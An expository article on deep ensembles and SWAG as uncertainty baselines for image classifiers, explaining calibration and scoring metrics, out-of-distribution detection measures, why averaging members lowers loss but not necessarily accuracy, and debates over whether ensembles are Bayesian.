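# Deep Ensembles and SWAG as uncertainty baselines for image classifiers, and their trade-off against in-distribution accuracy

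## What a classifier's uncertainty means and how it is measured

Deep ensembles and SWAG are two methods for estimating how much to trust an image classifier's predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks of the same design, each trained separately from its own random start. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) needs only one training run. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that the network passes through near the end of training, samples networks from that distribution and averages their predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as an easy alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and Maddox and colleagues published SWAG in 2019. Researchers use both as baselines for newer methods.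 They check whether the predicted probabilities are right on ordinary test images, and whether uncertainty rises on images unlike the training data. An open question is whether better detection of unfamiliar images reduces performance on ordinary ones.

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of $K$ classes. For an image $x$, its last layer produces $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

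$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". A network trained to tell cats from dogs must divide its probability between cat and dog even for a picture of an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may put nearly all of the probability on one of them if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs.

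Classifiers also make confident mistakes on ordinary images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap averaged 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network on a 100-class benchmark and under 5 points for LeNet, an older five-layer network.

### Ambiguous images and limited data

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the image itself. A photograph of a desk, a keyboard and a coffee mug has three defensible labels, and more training images would not reveal which one the annotator picked. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has many such pictures, and Li and colleagues found that networks' predictions are markedly less certain for them than for other test images.

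Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, but they give different predictions for an image whose label the training images do not determine. More relevant data would rule out some of those settings.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, an image may be ambiguous at 32 by 32 pixels but clear at full resolution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes even the usual criterion, that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove. The distinction is still useful for describing what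 a method is meant to capture, but a number labelled "epistemic" is an estimate that depends on assumptions.

Bayesian statistics gives epistemic uncertainty a precise form. Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is a probability distribution over weight settings, high for settings that fit the training images and agree with prior assumptions. The Bayesian model average weighs the prediction of every setting by its posterior probability:

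$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

With little data, the posterior is broad and the average mixes conflicting predictions. As the data grow without limit, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

Nobody can compute this integral for a modern network, which has millions of weights. Even drawing faithful samples from the posterior is wildly expensive: according to Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, some sampling chains in the largest such experiment needed more than 60 million passes over the training images. Practical methods therefore put a simpler distribution $q(w)$ in place of the posterior, and a finite average in place of the integral:

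$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w)$$

Deep ensembles and SWAG both compute this average over $S$ weight settings. A deep ensemble takes the settings from the end points of $S$ separate training runs, while SWAG draws them from a Gaussian around the path of a single run.

### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

Take a test set of $n$ images with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the right one:

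$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_k\, p(k \mid x_i) = y_i\right]$$

It ignores the probabilities once they have picked a winner. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability of the correct class and nothing else:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Lower is better. An image whose true class got 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one whose true class got 0.01 adds 4.6. Some papers, Jordahn and colleagues' among them, report the same quantity with the sign reversed under the name expected log predictive density (ELPD), so that higher is better. The Brier score is a squared error over all the classes:

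$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p(k \mid x_i)\right)^2$$

Some papers define the Brier score without dividing by $K$, so absolute values from different papers may not match. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities, not by overstating or understating its confidence.

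A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its hit rate. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the mismatch by sorting the predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

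$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Suppose three classifiers label five photographs, each showing either a cat or a dog. Classifier A gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 every time and gets four right. Classifier B makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 0.99. Classifier C gives each of its choices a probability of 0.6 and gets three right.

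| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy | NLL | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0 |

Accuracy cannot tell A from B. NLL nearly doubles between them, and 99% of B's total comes from its one wrong answer.

Classifier C is there to show why NLL is not a measure of calibration. C is as well calibrated as A, but its NLL is higher because it is right less often. In a toy case this simple the two influences separate exactly. For a two-class classifier with constant confidence $c$ and hit rate $a$,

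$$\text{NLL} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c) = \underbrace{H(a)}_{\text{set by the hit rate}} + \underbrace{a \ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}}_{\text{zero when } c = a}$$

where $H(a) = -a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. No choice of confidence can remove the $H(a)$ term. For B the two parts are 0.500 and 0.429; for C they are 0.673 and zero. So a lower NLL may reflect more correct answers or better-matched confidence, and the number alone does not tell which. The proper scoring rules do not even have to agree with each other: NLL ranks C ahead of B, while the Brier score ranks B ahead of C, because the Brier penalty for a single image has a ceiling and $-\ln p$ has none.

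On real classifiers, NLL depends heavily on accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared many ensembling techniques and found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy. The two can still move in opposite directions. During part of a network's training on the 100-class benchmark, Guo and colleagues saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, because the network was classifying more images correctly but was overconfident in its predictions.

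ECE has a different problem in that it doesn't measure how useful the predictions are. If ten classes are equally common in the test set, a classifier that assigns 0.1 to every class for every image has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. Ashukha and colleagues add that ECE uses only the top class's probability, changes with the choice of bins, and is a biased estimate from finite samples, with a bias that can differ between models. Small differences in ECE between two methods are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

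### Temperature scaling

Classifier B's overconfidence has a cheap remedy. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise NLL on labelled validation images not used in training. For B, this would give a $T$ of about 3.3, which turns every 0.99 into 0.8 and makes B identical to A.

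Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property in general, and that raising the temperature raises the entropy of the predicted probabilities. They also warn that if a classifier gets every image in a small validation set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and scaling then adds overconfidence. For an ensemble, scaling the logarithms of the averaged probabilities preserves the predicted class, but scaling each member separately before averaging can change it.

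Temperature scaling fits only one number, but in the tests by Guo and colleagues it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. One uncertainty method may therefore look better than another partly because its temperature happened to suit the test set. Ashukha and colleagues argue that NLL comparisons are fair only when each method uses its own best temperature. In one of their ImageNet examples, averaging predictions over several distorted copies of each test image lowered a deep ensemble's log-likelihood without temperature scaling but raised it with scaling. Scaling also raised the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy above 0.95, which is roughly what one would expect once the removable part of the miscalibration is gone.

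Temperature scaling does not help a classifier distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It fits the temperature on validation images from the same source as the training data, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a classifier whose confidence is calibrated on those images can still be confidently wrong on images from other sources.

### Predictive entropy and mutual information

NLL and ECE need the correct labels, which a deployed classifier does not have. A system that should flag doubtful images needs a score $u(x)$ that depends on the predictions alone. One minus the confidence is the simplest. With several networks there is more to work with. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_S$ from $S$ networks. Predictive entropy measures how spread out that average is:

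$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}(k) \ln \bar{p}(k)$$

It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction gives the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. In the standard interpretation, the entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part.

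Unlike predictive entropy, mutual information distinguishes an image for which every ensemble member's prediction is uncertain from one for which the members make confident but conflicting predictions. With two members and two classes, if both members output (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so mutual information is zero. If one member instead outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is only 0.056, so mutual information is about 0.637.

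In tests, mutual information detects unfamiliar images less well than this theory suggests, partly because a finite ensemble limits how large it can be. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $N$ members and $C$ classes, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln \min(C, N)$. For five members and ten classes, the limit is 1.609, while predictive entropy can reach 2.303.

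A less obvious limit on mutual information applies when the members are confident. If one member outputs (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1), the predictive entropy is 0.199. Average member entropy accounts for 0.163 of that, which leaves 0.036 for mutual information. This is the highest mutual information that two members can have at that predictive entropy with two classes, so most of the total has to be counted as aleatoric, whatever its cause. Christensen and colleagues place this constrained zone where the average member entropy is at most $\ln(2)/N$ for $N$ members, or about 0.139 for five. They proved the shape of its boundary for two classes; for more classes it is a conjecture that their simulations support. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this zone. In the experiments, the share of mutual information in total uncertainty fell as the networks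 grew, to roughly 20% for the largest. Low mutual information from a large, confident ensemble is therefore not good evidence that the ensemble has seen enough data.

### Images unlike the training data

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and classes as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source or from classes absent in training. Four datasets supply most of the test cases:

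- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, in 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 32-by-32 crops of digits from house numbers in Google Street View.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

A typical experiment trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, then mixes CIFAR-10 test images with images from SVHN or CIFAR-100 to see whether the uncertainty score separates the two sources.

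A good classifier should still label a corrupted image of a known class correctly, perhaps with less confidence. Researchers call this kind of corruption covariate shift and test robustness to it on datasets such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply blur, noise and other distortions at increasing severity. The labels remain valid, so accuracy, NLL and ECE still apply. An image from an unknown class (semantic shift) has no correct label, so the classifier should flag it. Papers use different terms for these cases. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution, whereas Ashukha and colleagues include them in out-of-domain data. A result "on OOD data" can therefore refer to either robustness to corruption or detection of unknown classes, depending on the paper.

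OOD sets also vary in difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it also shows individual objects, and SVHN as far-OOD because its house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both meaning and low-level appearance. They found no such clear division for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and the near-OOD label there partly reflects where those detectors did poorly. *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near-OOD sets as those with new classes in a familiar visual style, and far-OOD sets as those that also change the style.

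The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID image, so it can be computed by comparing all pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{in}}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{\text{out}}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[u(x_j^{\text{out}}) > u(x_i^{\text{in}})\right]$$

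with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, looks at one operating point. Let $\tau$ be the lowest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. Then

$$\text{FPR@95} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{\text{out}}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[u(x_j^{\text{out}}) \le \tau\right]$$

is the share of OOD images that slip through.

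AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. If 94 of 100 ID images score 0.1, the other six are ambiguous and score 1.0, and every OOD image scores 0.9, then AUROC is 0.94, which looks excellent. But accepting 95 of the ID images requires raising the threshold to 1.0, which also accepts every OOD image, so FPR@95 is 100%. The example is extreme, but ambiguous ID images are a real obstacle. When Li and colleagues compared only the multi-label pictures in ImageNet with images of unknown classes, AUROC fell to about 0.6. An uncertainty score measures how hard it is to decide which known label fits, and that can be as hard for an ambiguous familiar image as for an unfamiliar one.

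FPR@95 can also mislead because its value depends on which class is treated as positive. The formula treats ID images as positive, as did the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the invented example, their version gives 6% and the formula gives 100%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score is reversed along with the labels.

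AUROC is also used to test whether uncertainty predicts a classifier's own mistakes. Ashukha and colleagues point out that these values can't be compared between classifiers, because each classifier makes different mistakes and so has a different sorting problem. In OOD detection, AUROC values can be compared because every classifier has to separate the same two sets of images.

An AUROC of 0.9 means little alone, since it might be mediocre against SVHN and very good against a near-OOD set. Researchers therefore compare a new method with a baseline, which is a simple, reproducible method run on the same data and network design. The usual lower baseline in OOD detection is the maximum softmax probability of a single network, which needs no extra computation. Deep ensembles commonly serve as the upper baseline, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods in their survey against both. They also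 recommend comparing methods at matched compute, because an ensemble of five networks has had five times the training of the single network it outperforms.

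## How a deep ensemble is trained and why averaging its members helps

A deep ensemble needs almost no new code. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take an ordinary classifier and train it several times over:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual cross-entropy loss already is one, because it is the NLL of the training labels. The Brier score would also do.
2. Give each of the $M$ networks its own random initial weights.
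3. Train each network on the entire training set, with the images in a fresh random order. The networks exchange nothing during training, so they can run at the same time on different machines.
4. For a new image, run all $M$ networks and average their probabilities with equal weights.

The recommended ensemble size is $M = 5$.

The original recipe also has an optional ingredient, adversarial training. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that raises the network's loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and loss $\ell$, the method computes

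$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(w, x, y)\right)$$

which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The recommended $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixels between 0 and 255. The network then minimises $\ell(w, x, y) + \ell(w, x', y)$, which makes its predictions smoother around the training images.

Adversarial training helped most when few networks were averaged. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it improved results at every ensemble size and did better than moving the pixels in random directions. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as $M$ grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left it out on ImageNet to save computation and concluded that it is not strictly necessary. Later descriptions, such as the one in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*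 (Thuy and Benoit, 2024), omit it, and "deep ensemble" now usually means the four steps without it.

### Random starts instead of resampled data

The members have to differ, since averaging identical networks changes nothing. The classic way to get different members is bagging, which trains each one on a bootstrap sample: $N$ images drawn at random, with replacement, from a training set of $N$. Some images come up several times and others never. The probability that a given image comes up at least once is

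$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each member would see only about 31,600 distinct ones.

Bagging makes sense for models whose training always ends at the same solution, because resampling the data is then the only source of variety. Training a neural network can end at many different solutions, depending partly on the initial weights and the order of the images. Random starts therefore provide variety without resampling, whereas a bootstrap sample leaves out over a third of the distinct images each member could train on. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and they cite a 2015 study in which Lee and colleagues independently found that it hurts accuracy.

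Bagging is one example of a trade-off in which each member gets worse so that the members disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* by training 574 ensembles, most of them with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised disagreement between members. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. For large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training and 70.16% with the strongest reward for disagreement.

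Abe and colleagues' explanation is that a large network classifies most images correctly and with high confidence. When every member puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, a reward for disagreement can only work by lowering the probability that some member gives that class. The reward also can't single out the images that the ensemble would get wrong. In their analysis, an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had created the most disagreement.

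Mixing different network designs doesn't have this drawback, and it gave slightly better ensembles when the members were equally good. Using stronger members helped much more, even though their predictions differ less from one another.

### Why the average has a lower loss

Take one image, and let $q_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to its true class. The ensemble gives that class the mean probability $\bar{q}$. Jensen's inequality for the convex function $-\ln$ states that

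$$-\ln \bar{q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(-\ln q_m\right)$$

The left side is the ensemble's NLL on this image and the right side is the members' average NLL. The proof is short. The curve $-\ln q$ bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at $\bar{q}$:

$$-\ln q_m \;\ge\; -\ln \bar{q} - \frac{q_m - \bar{q}}{\bar{q}}$$

Averaging both sides over the members removes the last term, because the $q_m$ average to $\bar{q}$, and leaves the inequality. It holds for every image, so it also holds for the average over any test set. The proof does not require the images to resemble the training data or the networks to perform well.

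If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class of an image, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The ensemble assigns the class a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.357. Averaging guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss, but a single member can still do far better, as the first does here.

The gap between the two sides, here 0.043, measures how much the members disagree. It is zero only if all members give the true class the same probability. Members at 0.99 and 0.41 also average 0.7, but their gap is 0.094. For small differences, the gap is roughly the variance of the $q_m$ divided by $2\bar{q}^2$, which gives 0.041 for the members at 0.9 and 0.5. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) interprets the gap as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For these members the ratio is about 1.04, so the ensemble's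 probability for the true class is about 4% higher than the geometric mean of its members' probabilities.

The same argument applies to the Brier score, which is also convex. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, point out that the gap between the members' average Brier score and the ensemble's is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. With two classes, the members at 0.9 and 0.5 have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The ensemble scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, shows algebraically that every term containing the label cancels. So one can compute how much averaging improves the Brier score without labels. That isn't possible for NLL, whose gap depends on the true class.

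The ensemble's loss therefore equals the members' average loss minus their disagreement. More disagreement is guaranteed to lower the ensemble's loss only if the average loss stays the same, which it did not in the experiments with large networks.

A single wider network can also provide a similar gain. In the 2022 paper, one such network reached nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks (a common 18-layer design). Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images.

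Does adding another member always help? Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that for a convex loss, the expected loss never rises with $M$. The trick is to write the average of three predictions as the average of the three possible pairs:

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} + \frac{p_1 + p_3}{2} + \frac{p_2 + p_3}{2}\right)$$

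Because the loss is convex, a three-member ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of the two-member ensembles that can be formed from it. The members differ only in their random starts, so every two-member ensemble has the same expected loss, and the three-member ensemble's expected loss can't exceed it. The same argument works for any ensemble size $M$.

The theorem depends on the members being interchangeable. If the third member is a copy of the first, the average counts that network twice, and the expected loss of the three is at least as high as that of the original pair. The theorem also covers only expected loss, so adding a particular sixth network can still make a particular ensemble of five worse.

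For the Brier score one can also work out how quickly the returns diminish. With independent members, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}_M] = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{V}{M}$$

where $\text{Brier}_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and $V$ is the variance of a single network's predictions across random starts. Two members get half of the possible improvement, five get 80% and ten get 90%. This fits the original ImageNet results remarkably well: extrapolating from the scores for one and two networks predicts 0.276 thousandths for ten, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured 0.275. Five is thus a reasonable default, though there is nothing special about it.

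### Accuracy has no such guarantee

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, and the corresponding loss (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one) isn't convex, so averaging the members' probabilities can lower accuracy. Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat, with "dog" as the only alternative, and give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average for "cat" is 0.40, so the ensemble predicts "dog".

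If a test set contained only such pictures and the members took turns being confidently wrong, each member would have an accuracy of 67% and the ensemble would have an accuracy of 0%. The ensemble's NLL would still be lower than the members' average, at 0.916 compared with 1.166, because of Jensen's inequality.

Real test sets are very different from this, and ensembles usually do raise accuracy. Mattei and Garreau's theory helps explain why. Under some regularity conditions, which they admit are not so mild, the probability that an ensemble of $M$ networks classifies an image correctly eventually rises with $M$ if an infinitely large ensemble would classify it correctly, and eventually falls if it would not. Enlarging an ensemble of good networks therefore helps on many images and hurts on a few.

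A small network trained to tell melanoma from a benign growth in skin images illustrates this. The ensemble consisted of different versions of that network, made by dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. As the number of versions grew, accuracy rose on the images that an unlimited number of versions would classify correctly and fell on the others, with no clear trend overall. NLL fell in both groups.

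### What averaging does to confidence

An ensemble is never more confident, on any image, than its members are on average. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the ensemble picks. Each member gives $\hat{y}$ at most as much probability as it gives its own favourite class, so

$$\bar{p}(\hat{y} \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(\hat{y} \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_m(k \mid x)$$

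Wu and Gales (2021) use this inequality to analyse ensemble calibration in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*. The ensemble's confidence equals its members' average confidence when they all favour the same class, so averaging lowers confidence only on images where they favour different classes. Predictive entropy is more sensitive to disagreement, because the ensemble's entropy exceeds the members' average entropy whenever their probabilities differ.

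Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how the members' confidence compared with their accuracy before averaging. Suppose two members classify 100 images into two classes, always with confidence 0.9. They agree on 80 images. On the other 20 they pick opposite classes, so the average is 0.5 for each class and a coin toss decides. I assume that each member is right on 10 of those 20, and that the coin toss is too.

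| | Overconfident members | Calibrated members |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 80 agreed images | 72 | 80 |
| Each member's confidence and accuracy | 0.90 and 0.82 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Ensemble's confidence and accuracy | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.82 and 0.90 |
| ECE of each member | 0.08 | 0 |
| ECE of the ensemble | 0 | 0.08 |

Averaging lowers confidence by the same amount in both columns, which corrects an error in the first column but creates one in the second. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) confirms that averaging can destroy calibration even when every member is perfectly calibrated.

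Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an exact version for two classes. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of one class, and let $Y$ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. Their score is

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the error implied by the classifier's own probabilities. A positive score means the classifier is overconfident, and a negative score means it is underconfident. Averaging the members reduces the actual error by the variance between them and raises the implied error by the same amount, so the score falls by twice that variance.

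Deep ensembles have a reputation for good calibration because modern networks are often overconfident and averaging lowers their confidence. Some training methods instead make networks underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that this is typical of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Averaging underconfident networks makes their calibration worse. They also saw this with SWAG on CIFAR-100 with mixup, where the ECE was 3.3% for individual networks and 5.5% for their average.

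The proposed remedy is to average the members' predictions first and then fit a single temperature to the result. In tests with little training data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10), this could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) instead applies one shared temperature to every member before averaging, so each member can be checked individually.

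### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

One could also average the members' logits and apply the softmax once at the end. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to add up to one:

$$p_{\text{logit}}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_m(j \mid x)^{1/M}$$

In a two-class problem where two members give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities yields 0.70 and averaging the logits yields 0.75. A confident member has more influence when logits are averaged because its logits are larger. With three members at 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, averaging probabilities yields 0.46 and averaging logits yields 0.65, so the two methods pick different classes.

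Logit averaging also guarantees an NLL no higher than the members' average, as Jensen's inequality does for probability averaging. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that its NLL equals the members' average NLL plus $\ln Z$. Since a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, $Z$ is at most 1 and $\ln Z$ is never positive. The improvement, $-\ln Z$, is the same whichever class is correct, so here it can be computed without labels. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.112. Logit averaging has the lower NLL in that example if the favoured class is correct (0.288 against 0.357), but probability averaging does if it is wrong (1.204 against 1.386).

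The evidence doesn't settle whether averaging logits or probabilities is better for image classifiers. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), logit averaging had the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Plain probability averaging was worst, and calibrating the members first closed part of the gap. But those ensembles mixed audio and video networks, whose confidence levels may differ much more than those of networks with the same design. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combined pairs of models and found almost no difference in in-distribution accuracy between the two methods. Probability averaging remains the standard, although Abe and colleagues note in their diversity study that logit averaging is better founded according to recent theoretical work.

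### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Step 4 of the recipe has the same form as the finite average that approximates a Bayesian model average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues nevertheless presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. It neither specifies a prior nor samples from a posterior. They also relied on a distinction due to the statistician Thomas Minka. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data don't yet show which. An ensemble can instead combine models into a more powerful model than any of them, which is an advantage if no single model is correct.

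*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that Minka's distinction between ensembling and Bayesian model averaging doesn't apply to deep ensembles. The distinction applies to ensembles that enlarge the set of available hypotheses, but a deep ensemble combines repeated fits of one network design and isn't meant to enlarge that set. As the data identify the right function, the ensemble concentrates on it, just as a posterior would.

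They also argue that the purpose of Bayesian inference here is to compute the predictive average, and that faithful posterior samples aren't necessarily the most efficient way to do it. Two weight settings that make the same predictions are redundant in the average, however probable both are. A few networks that fit the data well and predict differently can approximate the average better than many samples from one small region. They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, small enough to compute a nearly exact answer with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding sampling method. The predictions of 50 independently trained networks were closer to that answer than those of a standard variational method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior and was far too confident between clusters of data.

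This is a good argument that deep ensembles can approximate a Bayesian average, but it doesn't show that they do so for large image classifiers. A Bayesian average weights each region of weight space by its total posterior probability, whereas an ensemble weights every training run equally. A region's share of the ensemble therefore depends on how often the optimiser ends up there, and nothing guarantees that this matches the region's posterior probability. Wild and colleagues concluded in 2024, using an idealised model of training, that ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members are trained jointly with an explicit term that pushes them apart.

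Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by dropping the assumption of a fixed prior. In empirical Bayes, one learns the prior from the data, by choosing the prior under which the observed data are most probable. If any prior at all is allowed, the best ones put all their mass on weight settings that maximise the likelihood of the training data. Every such setting has the same likelihood, say $c$, so Bayes' rule gives

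$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto c \cdot p(w) \propto p(w)$$

and the posterior equals the prior. Now suppose that each ensemble member reaches a maximum of the likelihood. A prior with equal mass on the $M$ members is then one of the optimal priors, it is also its own posterior, and the ensemble's prediction is an exact Bayesian average. This doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who kept the prior fixed.

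The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. Real training runs may not reach an exact maximum. More importantly, a prior with all its mass on one network satisfies the same conditions, so a single network trained to the maximum is also "exactly Bayesian" in this sense. The theorem therefore can't explain why five networks do better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't identify which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian updating trivial.

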